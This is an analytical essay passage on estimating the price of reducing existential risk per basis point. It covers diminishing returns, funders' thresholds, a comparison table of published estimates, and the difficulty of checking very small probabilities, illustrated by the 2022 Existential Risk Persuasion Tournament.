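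Suppose, for example, that solving a problem would lower existential risk by one percentage point, or 100 basis points, and that the solution could cost anything from $100 million to $100 billion. That range covers about ten doublings, so each doubling has about a 10% chance of success and an expected risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Going from $500 million to $1 billion costs $500 million and buys ten basis points, an average of $50 million each. But the price rises along the way. The next basis point costs

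**total already spent × ln 2 ÷ 10,**

which is about $35 million at the start of that doubling and about $70 million at the end. Once the total reaches $10 billion, a basis point costs about $700 million.

A small donor can still treat returns as proportional to the amount given, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. When total spending is $1 billion, reducing risk by a further thousandth of a basis point costs about $70,000, and a reduction ten times as large costs almost exactly ten times as much. Using the average cost over the last doubling of spending, $50 million per basis point, would understate what the donor has to pay.

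#### What the formula leaves out

The calculation above doesn't account for the field's failure so far. If the field has spent $1 billion without success, and would know if it had succeeded, the difficulty must be above $1 billion, and the remaining probability is concentrated on a narrower range. The y ÷ x in the formula becomes y ÷ z, and the next basis point costs about $46 million instead of $70 million. This adjustment makes sense for fusion, where success is obvious, but less sense for a defence against a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because it may be impossible to tell whether the defence already works.

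The formula also assumes that spending y is certain to solve the problem, and some problems can't be solved at all. Cotton-Barratt makes this criticism of a similar model, the Pareto distribution, in which the return on the next dollar is also inversely proportional to the money already spent. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he allows for failure by multiplying by p, the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion, he assumes spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Another dollar of research is then worth roughly 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × ln 100), or $22. If a 50% chance required a ten-thousandfold increase, the value would fall only to $11, because the formula uses the logarithm of the increase. Being wrong about how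 hard the problem is therefore matters less than being wrong about the size of the benefit or the amount of money in the field.

Kwa similarly argues that few soluble problems are ten times harder than a typical one, which he takes to have a 10% chance of being solved per doubling of spending. His reason is that at 1% per doubling, even a thousandfold increase in spending would give only a 10% chance of success. In the example, a 1% chance per doubling would raise the price at $1 billion from $70 million to $700 million. Kwa makes an exception for problems, like teleportation, that may be impossible or that nobody knows how to begin working on.

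The amount already spent is hard to estimate. The guide to pitfalls warns against defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance but narrowly when counting the work done on it. If returns are logarithmic, someone who overlooks 90% of past spending will underestimate the cost of a further reduction tenfold.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that if the world needs a solution by some date, z should also include everything that people will spend before then. If people have spent $1 billion on a field but will have spent $10 billion when the danger arrives, the price to use is $700 million.

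He applied this to AI, comparing safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with work aimed at it arriving 20 to 70 years after 2015. The median guesses from researchers at his institute were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the late case would receive ten times as many resources in total. On these figures, extra work on the early case was 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable. But the guesses about resources ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and when he assumed that work done now would attract more work later, work on the late case was 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case.

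#### Whole fields

Reducing a risk usually means solving many problems. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argues that the same curve should describe a whole field of research or lobbying. If the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and the harder ones aren't generally more valuable, people will tend to solve the easy ones first. Each doubling of total spending then solves about as many problems as the previous one.

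In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt tested how much this depends on choosing problems well. He imagined 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers who divide their effort equally among the unsolved ones. Raising total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the return on the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

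The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while research budgets have grown exponentially, as would happen with logarithmic returns, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that there may be other causes. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted the leading contributors to various fields and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in young ones. If progress grows with the square root of spending, a tenfold increase in spending raises the price of further progress about threefold. A basis point that costs $70 million when spending is $1 billion would then cost about $220 million at $10 billion, rather than the $700 million it would cost with logarithmic returns. Much work on existential risk is young, so square-root growth may fit it better. However, none of this evidence measures the probability of a catastrophe.

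### Checking the margin against the total

It is hard to judge directly whether $1,000 lowers existential risk by 10^-17 or by 10^-6. Estimating how much a very large sum could lower it is easier, and the two estimates have to be consistent.

World output is about $100 trillion a year, enough for 10^11 donations of $1,000. If each donation lowers the risk by 10^-17, the larger of Matthews's two numbers, spending a year of world output would lower it by 10^-6, or one in a million, and by even less with diminishing returns. This is believable for asteroids, since the whole risk is only about one in a million. But if the risk were 10%, it would mean that humanity could do almost nothing about it even if everyone worked on it for a year.

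At the other extreme, if $1,000 buys a 10^-6 reduction in risk and returns are proportional, $100 million buys 100,000 × 10^-6 = 0.1, which removes a 10% risk entirely. Anyone who doubts that $100 million could do this must either lower the estimate or believe that returns diminish quickly. If returns are logarithmic, the estimate is possible for a field that has spent $10 million, since it implies that the next doubling of spending removes 0.7 percentage points of risk. For a field that has spent $500 million, it would imply that the next doubling removes 35 percentage points, more than the whole risk.

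Someone who thinks that another $10 billion would reduce existential risk by between 0.01 and 1 percentage points should also think that each $1,000 of it would, on average, reduce the risk by between 10^-11 and 10^-9. This hundredfold range is far narrower than the range from 10^-17 to 10^-6.

When returns diminish, averages also set limits on what the next dollar can do:

**average return on future spending ≤ return on the next dollar ≤ average return on past spending.**

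Each dollar buys less risk reduction than the one before, so the next dollar buys more than the average later dollar and less than the average dollar already spent. Its price per basis point is therefore lower than the later average and higher than the average so far. The table shows this for the example in which each doubling removes ten basis points.

| Total already spent | Average price over the last doubling | Price of the next basis point | Average price over the next doubling |
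|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $25 million | $35 million | $50 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $70 million | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $700 million | $1 billion |

Because of the ceiling, a field's past results can make the next donation look more effective than it is. In the example, increasing the field's spending from $100 million to $1 billion bought an expected risk reduction of 33 basis points for $900 million, or $27 million per basis point. A donor who relied on that average would expect more than twice the reduction that the next dollar delivers.

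The SoGive paper sets limits on what donors should pay per basis point of risk reduction, based on the hypothetical cost of eliminating existential risk entirely. The lower limit, about $5.4 million per basis point, assumes that people trying to reduce existential risk spend all their money and bring the risk to zero. The author thinks that would be a good outcome, so funders should eagerly accept any project at that price. The upper limit assumes a "mega Manhattan project" that brings the risk from 100% to zero by employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each. Using the geometric mean of the endpoints of each range gives a total cost of about $32 trillion, or roughly $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points.

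Neither figure is evidence of what risk reduction costs, because nobody knows whether either effort would succeed. But if the giant project would work and returns diminish, some way to reduce risk must be available now for less than $3 billion per basis point, so a project that costs more is a poor buy. The author admits that a price limit for humanity doesn't strictly apply to a small group of donors, who may care more about the future, but still treats a higher price as a sign of gross inefficiency.

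These limits fail when returns come in steps. Suppose a defence works only once it has received $1 billion, and it has received $500 million so far. The next dollar alone would achieve nothing, so its return is below the high average return on the next $500 million. Once the total is one dollar short of $1 billion, the next dollar produces the whole benefit, so its return is above the average return on past spending, which is zero. Poor results so far may therefore mean that a project is hopeless, or only that it is unfinished.

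### Small contributions to a stepped project

A small donation can still have a proportional expected effect on a project that reduces risk only when fully funded, if the donor is unsure how much others will give. Suppose a network of shelters costs $1 billion and lowers existential risk by one basis point (10^-4) if completed, but does nothing otherwise. A donor considering a $1 million donation thinks others will give between $500 million and $1.5 billion in total, with every amount in that range equally likely. The donation makes a difference only if the others give at least $999 million but less than $1 billion. The chance of that is $1 million ÷ $1 billion, or one in 1,000, so the expected risk reduction is 10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7. The donation is a thousandth of the project's cost, and its expected benefit is a thousandth of the benefit of completing the project.

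The match is exact only because the range is $1 billion wide. If the others will give between $900 million and $1.1 billion, the chance that the donation completes the funding is one in 200, and the donation is worth five times its proportional share. If they are certain to give less than $900 million, the donation is worth nothing, even though it brings the project closer to its goal.

Uncertainty about the threshold has a similar effect. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024), finm considers someone who adds to the work that the rest of the world will do anyway. If the difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold range, and others will spend $1 billion, another $10 million raises the chance of success by ln(1.01) ÷ ln(1,000), or about 0.14 percentage points. Someone who assumed that the problem would take $1.005 billion would conclude that the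 $10 million was certain to solve it. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt noted that a single estimate can also make the work look worse than it is, since someone who assumed a difficulty of $5 billion would think the $10 million was wasted.

His other comment was that extra money often brings a solution forward rather than deciding whether there will ever be one. If other funders are giving $100 million a year and will complete the shelters anyway, a $1 million donation opens them a hundredth of a year, or about four days, sooner. If the shelters lower the risk by one basis point over a century, spread evenly, opening four days sooner lowers it by 10^-8, a tenth of the figure above. The donation also saves the other funders $1 million, and much of its value may depend on what they do with that money.

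## What a basis point is estimated to cost

Published figures for lowering existential risk by one basis point range from about $1 million to more than $100 billion. They vary partly because people disagree about what money can achieve, and partly because the figures answer different questions. Some are estimates of what the reduction would cost. Others are calculations of what it is worth, such as $4 billion if only people alive today count. Others are proposed funding bars, the most a funder should pay for it.

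### What it is worth and what to pay

Nuño Sempere wrote *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the SoGive paper discussed above, some years before he published it in July 2026. He suspects that people have confused what a project is worth with the bar for funding it, and so have overpriced longtermist projects. He draws an analogy with headphones, which he once estimated were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him, if good, in better mental health and productivity. He would probably pay $6,000 if he had no other option, but excellent headphones cost less than $500.

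Suppose a funder has $1 billion, values a basis point at $4 billion, and knows of ten projects that would each lower existential risk by one basis point for $100 million. Another project would lower it by one basis point for $1 billion. That project is worth four times its price, but funding it would mean giving up ten basis points to get one. When choosing among existential risk projects, the funder should compare each price with what the money could buy elsewhere in the field. The value of a basis point matters when the alternative is another cause, such as malaria. A funder who counts only people alive today should buy bed nets once no remaining project costs less than $4 billion per basis point.

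Two replies to Linch Zhang's 2021 question gave values in this sense. A reader called Khorton got $3.5 billion, using the calculation that gives $4 billion above but with 7 billion people instead of 8 billion. Sempere's reply at the time was $70 billion or more. He used the same inputs as Khorton but added future years, discounted at 5% a year, which multiplies the result by 20. Neither calculation uses any information about what it costs to reduce risk.

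### Zhang's figure and its descendants

In his own reply, Zhang said he would pay $100 million for a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk if the project had a solid estimate, and he leaned towards paying $300 million if the opportunity could not wait. At $1 billion, he leaned against funding the project itself but would pay for research and early work on it, since more money might enter the field later. He opposed funding anything that cost far more than $10 billion.

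He worked backwards to the $100 million from a project, which he did not name, that people had come to think worth funding though they had learned little new about it. The figure therefore depends on that one project's estimated effect and on what funders had come to accept. He set the higher levels in case he was too optimistic about the project and in case more money became available.

In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that his numbers were off the cuff and "very not robust". He now saw more reasons to think he had underestimated the cost of reducing risk than to think he had overestimated it. But he thought that overspending on marginal projects does more damage than underspending, so funders should err toward underspending. He also worried about an information cascade, in which people keep relying on one guess until it looks like a consensus.

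According to Sempere, Thomas Kwa worked backwards from Zhang's estimate to derive a private set of prices for other projects. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, used the median of the funding bars he had collected, a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar. That implies a price of about $460 million per basis point (10^-4 ÷ (2.17 × 10^-13)). Grilo used the median only in a calculation whose conclusion he went on to reject. Spencer Ericson's *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, also written for SoGive, expanded Grilo's list, found a median of $1 billion, and suggested this figure as a provisional bar for donors. But the list mixes costs and bars with values, including some of $99 billion or more that Sempere had calculated.

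In another reply to Zhang, Simon Skade asked how much higher existential risk would be if effective altruists lost some of their money, which he put at $50 billion in total. He guessed 10% if they lost nothing, 10.13% if they lost $2 billion, 12% if they lost $20 billion and 17% if they lost everything. On these guesses, the whole $50 billion reduces the risk by 700 basis points at an average of $71 million each, but the last $2 billion reduces it by only 13, at $154 million each. Skade used the second price as his bar because a new project would replace spending from that last $2 billion.

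Zach Stein-Perlman first guessed that $50 million of well-directed funding would reduce existential risk by one basis point. He lowered his estimate to $25 million after asking how much money he could take from existing work in exchange for that reduction and be indifferent to the trade. He suspected that other people's estimates were too high because they had asked themselves how much would comfortably be enough.

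William Kiely started from a claim by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health. At $4,250 a life, saving 800,000 lives through global health would cost $3.4 billion. Dividing by 10 and by 100 gives $340 million and $34 million per basis point. Kiely called this the wrong method because it assumes how effective the grants are and then converts that assumption into a price. The method can't help anyone decide whether reducing existential risk does more good than funding global health.

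### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described a much higher estimate in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Open Philanthropy had estimated that it could save the world for $200 trillion in expectation, which is $20 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points in a probability of 100%.

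The estimate was meant to help Open Philanthropy decide when to spend its money. A foundation that plans to spend all its money eventually should not fund a project today if its last dollar could do more good later, so it needs some idea of what that last dollar will buy. Open Philanthropy based the estimate on research to speed up the response to new pathogens, because this work could absorb a great deal of money and its benefits could be estimated with some confidence. Cotra said that the estimate was meant to be conservative, and that work on AI risk was probably more cost-effective. Open Philanthropy therefore expected to be able to reduce risk by a basis point for less than $20 billion.

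Even as a floor, the $20 billion figure depends on how one values the future. Reducing the risk by one basis point saves an expected 800,000 people alive today, so at $20 billion each life costs $25,000, five times what a malaria charity needs to save one. If all future generations count and the risk stays at 20% per century, the formula used earlier values a basis point at $25 billion, which makes the spending slightly more cost-effective than bed nets. Zhang was puzzled by the gap between Cotra's number and his own. The gap is much less puzzling if the $20 billion is read as a cautious comparison with global health, as Sempere also reads it, rather than as what Open Philanthropy expected to pay for its best projects.

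### Sempere's thresholds

Sempere wanted prices that funders could use to accept or reject a project without modeling it in detail. He proposed a low price at which funders should be enthusiastic, a high price at which they should refuse, and a middle price based on research they could fund instead.

#### All the money and all the risk

Sempere reached the low price by dividing the money available for reducing existential risk by the risk to be removed. He estimated that $3 billion to $15 billion was available, since Open Philanthropy had about $10 billion at the time, not all of it for this purpose, and other funders might exist. By his own judgement, the risk was 7% to 30% over roughly the next hundred years.

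The geometric means of these ranges are $6.7 billion and 14.5%, or 1,450 basis points. Dividing the first by the second gives $4.6 million per basis point. Sempere's model draws many random values from distributions fitted to the ranges, and produces a mean of $5.4 million per basis point and a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million.

This threshold reflects how rich the funders are more than what reducing risk costs. If their wealth doubled, the threshold would double too, even if every project cost the same. It would also rise if the risk fell, because the same money would be spread over less risk.

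#### A civilisation-wide project

The high price comes from the "mega Manhattan project" described in the last section. Its estimated cost per basis point has a median of about $3 billion and a mean of $6.6 billion, and Sempere's range is $400 million to $23 billion.

The result depends on his assumption that the project lowers the risk from 100% to zero. If the risk started at 10%, the same $32 trillion would buy only 1,000 basis points, at $32 billion each, and Open Philanthropy's $20 billion would then pass. So the threshold is too strict for anyone who thinks humanity would probably survive without the project, unless removing a smaller risk would also take a smaller project.

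#### The AI safety community

The third threshold is the only one of the three that tries to estimate the cost of existing work. If a donor can always pay for another capable researcher in AI safety, a project that does less good per dollar than the researcher isn't worth funding. Sempere used these ranges:

- The community has lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2% (1 to 200 basis points).
- It has 300 to 10,000 members.
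- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- The average career so far has lasted 3 to 7 years.

Multiplying the last three gives the total cost, and dividing by the reduction gives the price. With the geometric mean of each range, about 1,730 people at $102,000 a year for 4.6 years cost $810 million, and they lower the risk by 14 basis points, at $57 million each. Sempere reports a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $26.7 million. (The distributions in his model need not have their medians at the geometric means.)

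Sempere would have to multiply two probabilities to estimate one researcher's effect directly, rather than as a share of the community's: the chance that the researcher's approach is sound, and the chance that the work then prevents a catastrophe. He has no intuition for the second number. With the geometric means above, each researcher's share is 14 basis points divided by 1,730, or about one in 1.2 million. Most people couldn't say whether that figure is ten times too high, but they may have some view about whether the whole field has lowered the risk by 2% or by 0.01%.

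Even so, the top of that range is a judgement. Sempere thought that a reduction of 5% or more was clearly too high and settled on 2%. In a note, SoGive suspected that the true reduction could be larger, the community smaller and careers shorter, all of which would lower the price, but that each person could also cost more.

The estimate depends as much on how one averages the results as on the inputs. The mean price of a basis point in Sempere's model is $93.8 billion, thousands of times the median. In some of the model's random draws the community achieves almost nothing, and dividing its cost by such a small reduction gives an enormous price. If one averages the reduction per dollar instead, $1 million buys 0.136 basis points, so a basis point costs $7.4 million. A donor who wants the largest expected reduction should use that average, because a draw in which the money achieves nothing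 then counts as zero and can't dominate the result.

The price is also an average, and if returns diminish, the next researcher achieves less than the average one. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* made this objection to a similar division and suggested assuming logarithmic returns. If the community's spending has doubled five times to reach $810 million, and each doubling removed the same number of basis points, the next basis point costs about $200 million, three and a half times the average of $57 million.

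Sempere cites MATS, a programme that selects and mentors new AI safety researchers, as proof that donors can fund such people. He thinks it probably does at least as well as the community average because it attracts unusual talent. That could offset diminishing returns, though he doesn't estimate by how much.

He also counts only the good the community has done. He accepts that its total effect could be negative, because people in or near it helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their success drew in imitators who cared less about safety. He suggests funding research that seems unlikely to do harm, or assuming that AI already attracts so much attention that safety work can hardly add to it. If the community has raised the risk overall, its record can't be used to calculate a cost per basis point of risk reduction.

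### Rethink Priorities' model

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a model for comparing charities across causes. Users give a range for each input, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations to show the spread of possible results. One built-in example is a very large project on AI risk costing $8 billion to $20 billion. Sempere reports that, under the default settings, the project lowers existential risk by 0.6%, "or 1 basis point for $1.6M to $4M".

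This conversion is wrong. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the price is:

- $8 billion ÷ 60 = $133 million.
- $20 billion ÷ 60 = $333 million.

Sempere's figures would be right only if the project removed 5,000 basis points, which is half of a 100% risk. The mistake understates the project's cost by a factor of 83. At $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, the project would fall below his strictest cost threshold, but the corrected cost is several times the median for AI safety research.

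The corrected price may still be too low, because Sempere mentions a chance of a bad outcome but doesn't include it in the price. Under the default settings, the project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises the risk by 30% as much as a success would lower it. Subtracting this harm brings the price to between $150 million and $550 million, depending on whether the 0.6% already excludes the cases where the project backfires.

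The conversion also treats 0.6% as an absolute reduction, but Rethink Priorities says it measures a project's effect as a proportion of the yearly risk. If the 0.6% were a relative cut in a risk of 10%, the project would remove only six basis points, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion each. Rethink Priorities calls the model "an inadequate tool for definitive comparisons" and did not offer the default settings as a finding.

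Newer work by Rethink Priorities (2026), done for its Cross-Cause Fund, is closer to what a donor needs. It draws on existing research, outside experts and fund managers to estimate how much good the next dollar does in each of several charitable funds, and how quickly that falls as a fund receives more. But the results are estimates of welfare over six time periods, under eight attitudes to risk, and the announcement does not give a cost per basis point.

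### Government-scale prices

Some of the calculations discussed earlier also imply a cost per basis point. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package costs $40 billion per basis point if it lowers the risk by ten basis points, and $8 billion if it lowers the risk by 50, their best guess. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion of biosecurity spending lowers the risk by two basis points if the biological risk is 2% per century, which is $125 billion per basis point. In Jones's baseline case, which rests on assumed inputs, spending the first year's GDP lowers the risk by 25 basis points. For an economy of $30 trillion a year, that is $1.2 trillion per basis point.

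Diminishing returns could explain much of the gap between these prices and Zhang's. In the earlier example, where each doubling of spending removes ten basis points, the next basis point costs about $70 million after $1 billion of spending and about $7 billion after $100 billion. A foundation can fund only the cheapest measures, while a national programme has to fund expensive ones too. Shulman and Thornley also chose a deliberately low estimate of what their package would achieve, which raises the estimated cost of each basis point.

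### The prices compared

| Source | Date | Method | Price per basis point | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter on Ericson's post | Undated | Opinion about work to slow down AI | $1 million | Cost |
| Sempere, low threshold | Published 2026 | All available money ÷ all risk | $5.4 million | Bar |
| Stein-Perlman | Reply to 2021 question | Sum he would trade in either direction | $25 million | Bar |
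| Sempere, AI safety community | Published 2026 | Community's cost ÷ its effect | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion (median $26.7 million) | Cost, used as a bar |
| Kiely | Reply to 2021 question | Assumed advantage over global health | $34 million to $340 million | Cost, by assumption |
| Zhang | 2021 | Backwards from a project funders accepted, then adjusted upwards | $100 million to $1 billion | Bar |
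| Rethink Priorities, corrected | 2023 | Default settings of a model | $133 million to $333 million | Cost, as an illustration |
| Skade | Reply to 2021 question | Extra risk if $2 billion were lost | $154 million | Cost, used as a bar |
| Grilo | 2024 | Median of bars he collected | $460 million | Bar |
| Ericson | Undated | Median of a mixed list | $1 billion | Bar |
| Sempere, high threshold | Published 2026 | Civilisation-wide project | $3 billion | Bar |
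| Khorton | Reply to 2021 question | Lives saved now, at $5,000 each | $3.5 billion | Value |
| Shulman and Thornley | 2023 | Package of government measures | $8 billion to $40 billion | Cost |
| Cotra, in Wiblin and Harris | 2021 | Research on responding to pathogens | $20 billion | Conservative bar |
| Sempere's earlier reply | Reply to 2021 question | Lives saved, future years discounted | $70 billion | Value |
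| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 2017 | Assumed effect of biosecurity spending | $125 billion | Cost, by assumption |

Several of the figures between $100 million and $1 billion are less independent than they look. Grilo's and Ericson's medians summarise lists that include Zhang's number, and the people who replied to Zhang could read each other's answers. Skade's method and Sempere's community estimate start differently, but each relies on one person's guess about how much a large amount of money or work changes the risk. No estimate in the table was made by dividing the cost of an observed reduction in existential risk by its size. A funding bar is even weaker evidence, since a funder can say it would pay $100 million when no project is available at that price.

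The spread in these estimates can change where a donor should give. At $100 million per basis point, $1 million lowers existential risk by one in a million, which is 40 times the break-even reduction for a donor who counts only people alive today. At $1 billion, the reduction is four times the break-even, so this donor should fund existential risk reduction rather than malaria prevention at either price. At $20 billion, it is a fifth of the break-even, and the donor should buy bed nets unless future generations count too.

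Choosing between two existential risk projects takes far more precision. Zhang would fund a project at $100 million per basis point if it had a solid estimate behind it. Sempere would turn it down based on his median estimate for AI safety research, because the same money spent on researchers would lower the risk by nearly four times as much. But his range for that research runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, so he can't be confident that funding researchers would lower the risk more.

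## Why very small probabilities are hard to estimate

Every price in the last section depends on somebody's judgement of how much a sum of money changes a very small probability. Some probability judgements are easy to test, such as a weather forecaster's. Her forecasts are calibrated if her stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. A year or two of forecasts is enough to check this. Checking the very small probabilities that matter here in the same way would take more cases than anyone has.

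### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a forecaster gives each of n unrelated events the same very small probability p, and none of them happens. If p is right, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n cases without an event, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

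- 300 cases without an event put the rate below 1%.
- 30,000 cases put it below one in 10,000.
- Three million cases put it below one in a million.

Even three million cases would give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the rate is one in a million, the forecaster should expect three events, and three events are compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 in a million.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise held in 2022, had too few questions to check a probability of one in 10,000. Its 169 participants would have made about 29,000 forecasts if everyone had answered all 172 questions, but a single outcome settles every forecast on a given question, so there are at most 172 separate cases. If none of the events in those cases happened, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.7% on their probability. Forecasts of extinction are even harder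 to check because nobody could score them if extinction happened.

### What a score can detect

Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to rank forecasters. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both. The table compares a forecast of one in 1,000 with a forecast of one in a million.

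| Score | Forecast of 10^-3 | Forecast of 10^-6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, nothing happens | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier, the event happens | 0.998 | 0.999998 | 0.002 |
| Logarithmic, nothing happens | 0.0010005 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic, the event happens | 6.9 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

If the event doesn't happen, the two forecasts receive nearly the same score, even though they differ by a factor of 1,000. A forecaster who says 61% instead of 60% about something that does happen improves her logarithmic score by 0.017, about 16 times as much as she would gain by choosing the lower of the two rare-event forecasts. On the Brier score, she gains about 7,900 times as much. A ranking based on everyday questions is therefore almost no help in identifying who is right about rare ones.

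The small difference in logarithmic score accurately reflects how little evidence each case provides when nothing happens. Over 3,000 such cases the difference adds up to 3, which corresponds to odds of only 20 to 1 in favour of the smaller forecast (e^3 is about 20).

The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too, but never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

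Those figures are so large partly because F and G answer different questions in this example, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the difference between their forecasts of very unlikely events. In a real tournament they could answer the same questions, and the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, and only the 1,000 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. If G's floor were one in 1,000, the total would rise a hundredfold, to ten million. The thought experiment therefore exaggerates the difficulty, but no tournament has come close to even these smaller numbers.

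Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the logarithmic score gives an unsure forecaster an incentive to report a number towards the top of her range. If she gives zero probability to an event that then happens, she incurs an infinite penalty, but if she overestimates a rare risk, she loses very little. They specify in a note that she scores best on average by reporting the mean of her range, though the median might be closer to what we think of as her belief. If she gives even odds to 1% and one in a million, the mean is about 0.5%. But the mean is the right number for a donor who goes by expected value, so this incentive alone doesn't inflate the case for giving.

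### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar subjects with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about events less than two years away. Participants first made forecasts privately, then joined teams, argued online and revised their numbers. FRI paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

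Forecasters making predictions in 2022 about 2100 can't be rewarded for accuracy, because the outcome won't be known for decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to two teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer. They hoped that the best way to predict a careful team's answer would be to study the question carefully. The method gives quick feedback, but it can't correct an error that both teams share.

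FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gave the medians for AI to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| By 2100 | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
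|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups barely converged. The experts initially put the probability of extinction from AI at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger didn't put much weight even on that convergence, since news during those months may have changed people's forecasts as much as argument did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, reports that neither group materially influenced the other.

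Longer discussion did little to settle the disagreement about AI risk. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement of its earlier exercise, several participants complained that it took too much time and that comment threads were a poor place to argue. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. So FRI tried again with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. FRI reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. According to Karger, both groups came to understand each other's arguments but hardly changed their estimates. The best short-term question they could find, one that would have an answer by 2030, was expected to close about one percentage point of the gap. The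 groups were much closer over a thousand years, when the concerned group gave 40% to a set of very bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics gave 30%, so much of the dispute was about timing.

#### How accurate the participants were

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions, all short-range, had answers, and FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI's summary of the results, reports that both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but that as individuals they did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

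Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. One miss is weak evidence, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But under the logarithmic score, the superforecasters lose 1.3 points relative to the experts on that question. To make up the difference by forecasting one in a million rather than one in 1,000, they would need about 1,300 questions on which the event did not happen.

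The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, despite hopes that it would. People who were good at predicting other participants' answers did give lower estimates of extinction, but that is evidence about accuracy only if the other participants were accurate.

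### Five per cent or one in 15 million

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited online. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. These estimates lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts, or close to them. FRI then asked the same people again, this time showing them the true probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, such as death by lightning. The median fell to one in 15 million for extinction and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

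A 5% risk is 750,000 times as large as a risk of one in 15 million. At $5,000 per life saved, and counting only people alive today, eliminating the larger risk would be worth $2 trillion and eliminating the smaller one would be worth $2.7 million. No project could lower the smaller risk by a basis point (0.01 percentage points), because the entire risk is smaller than that.

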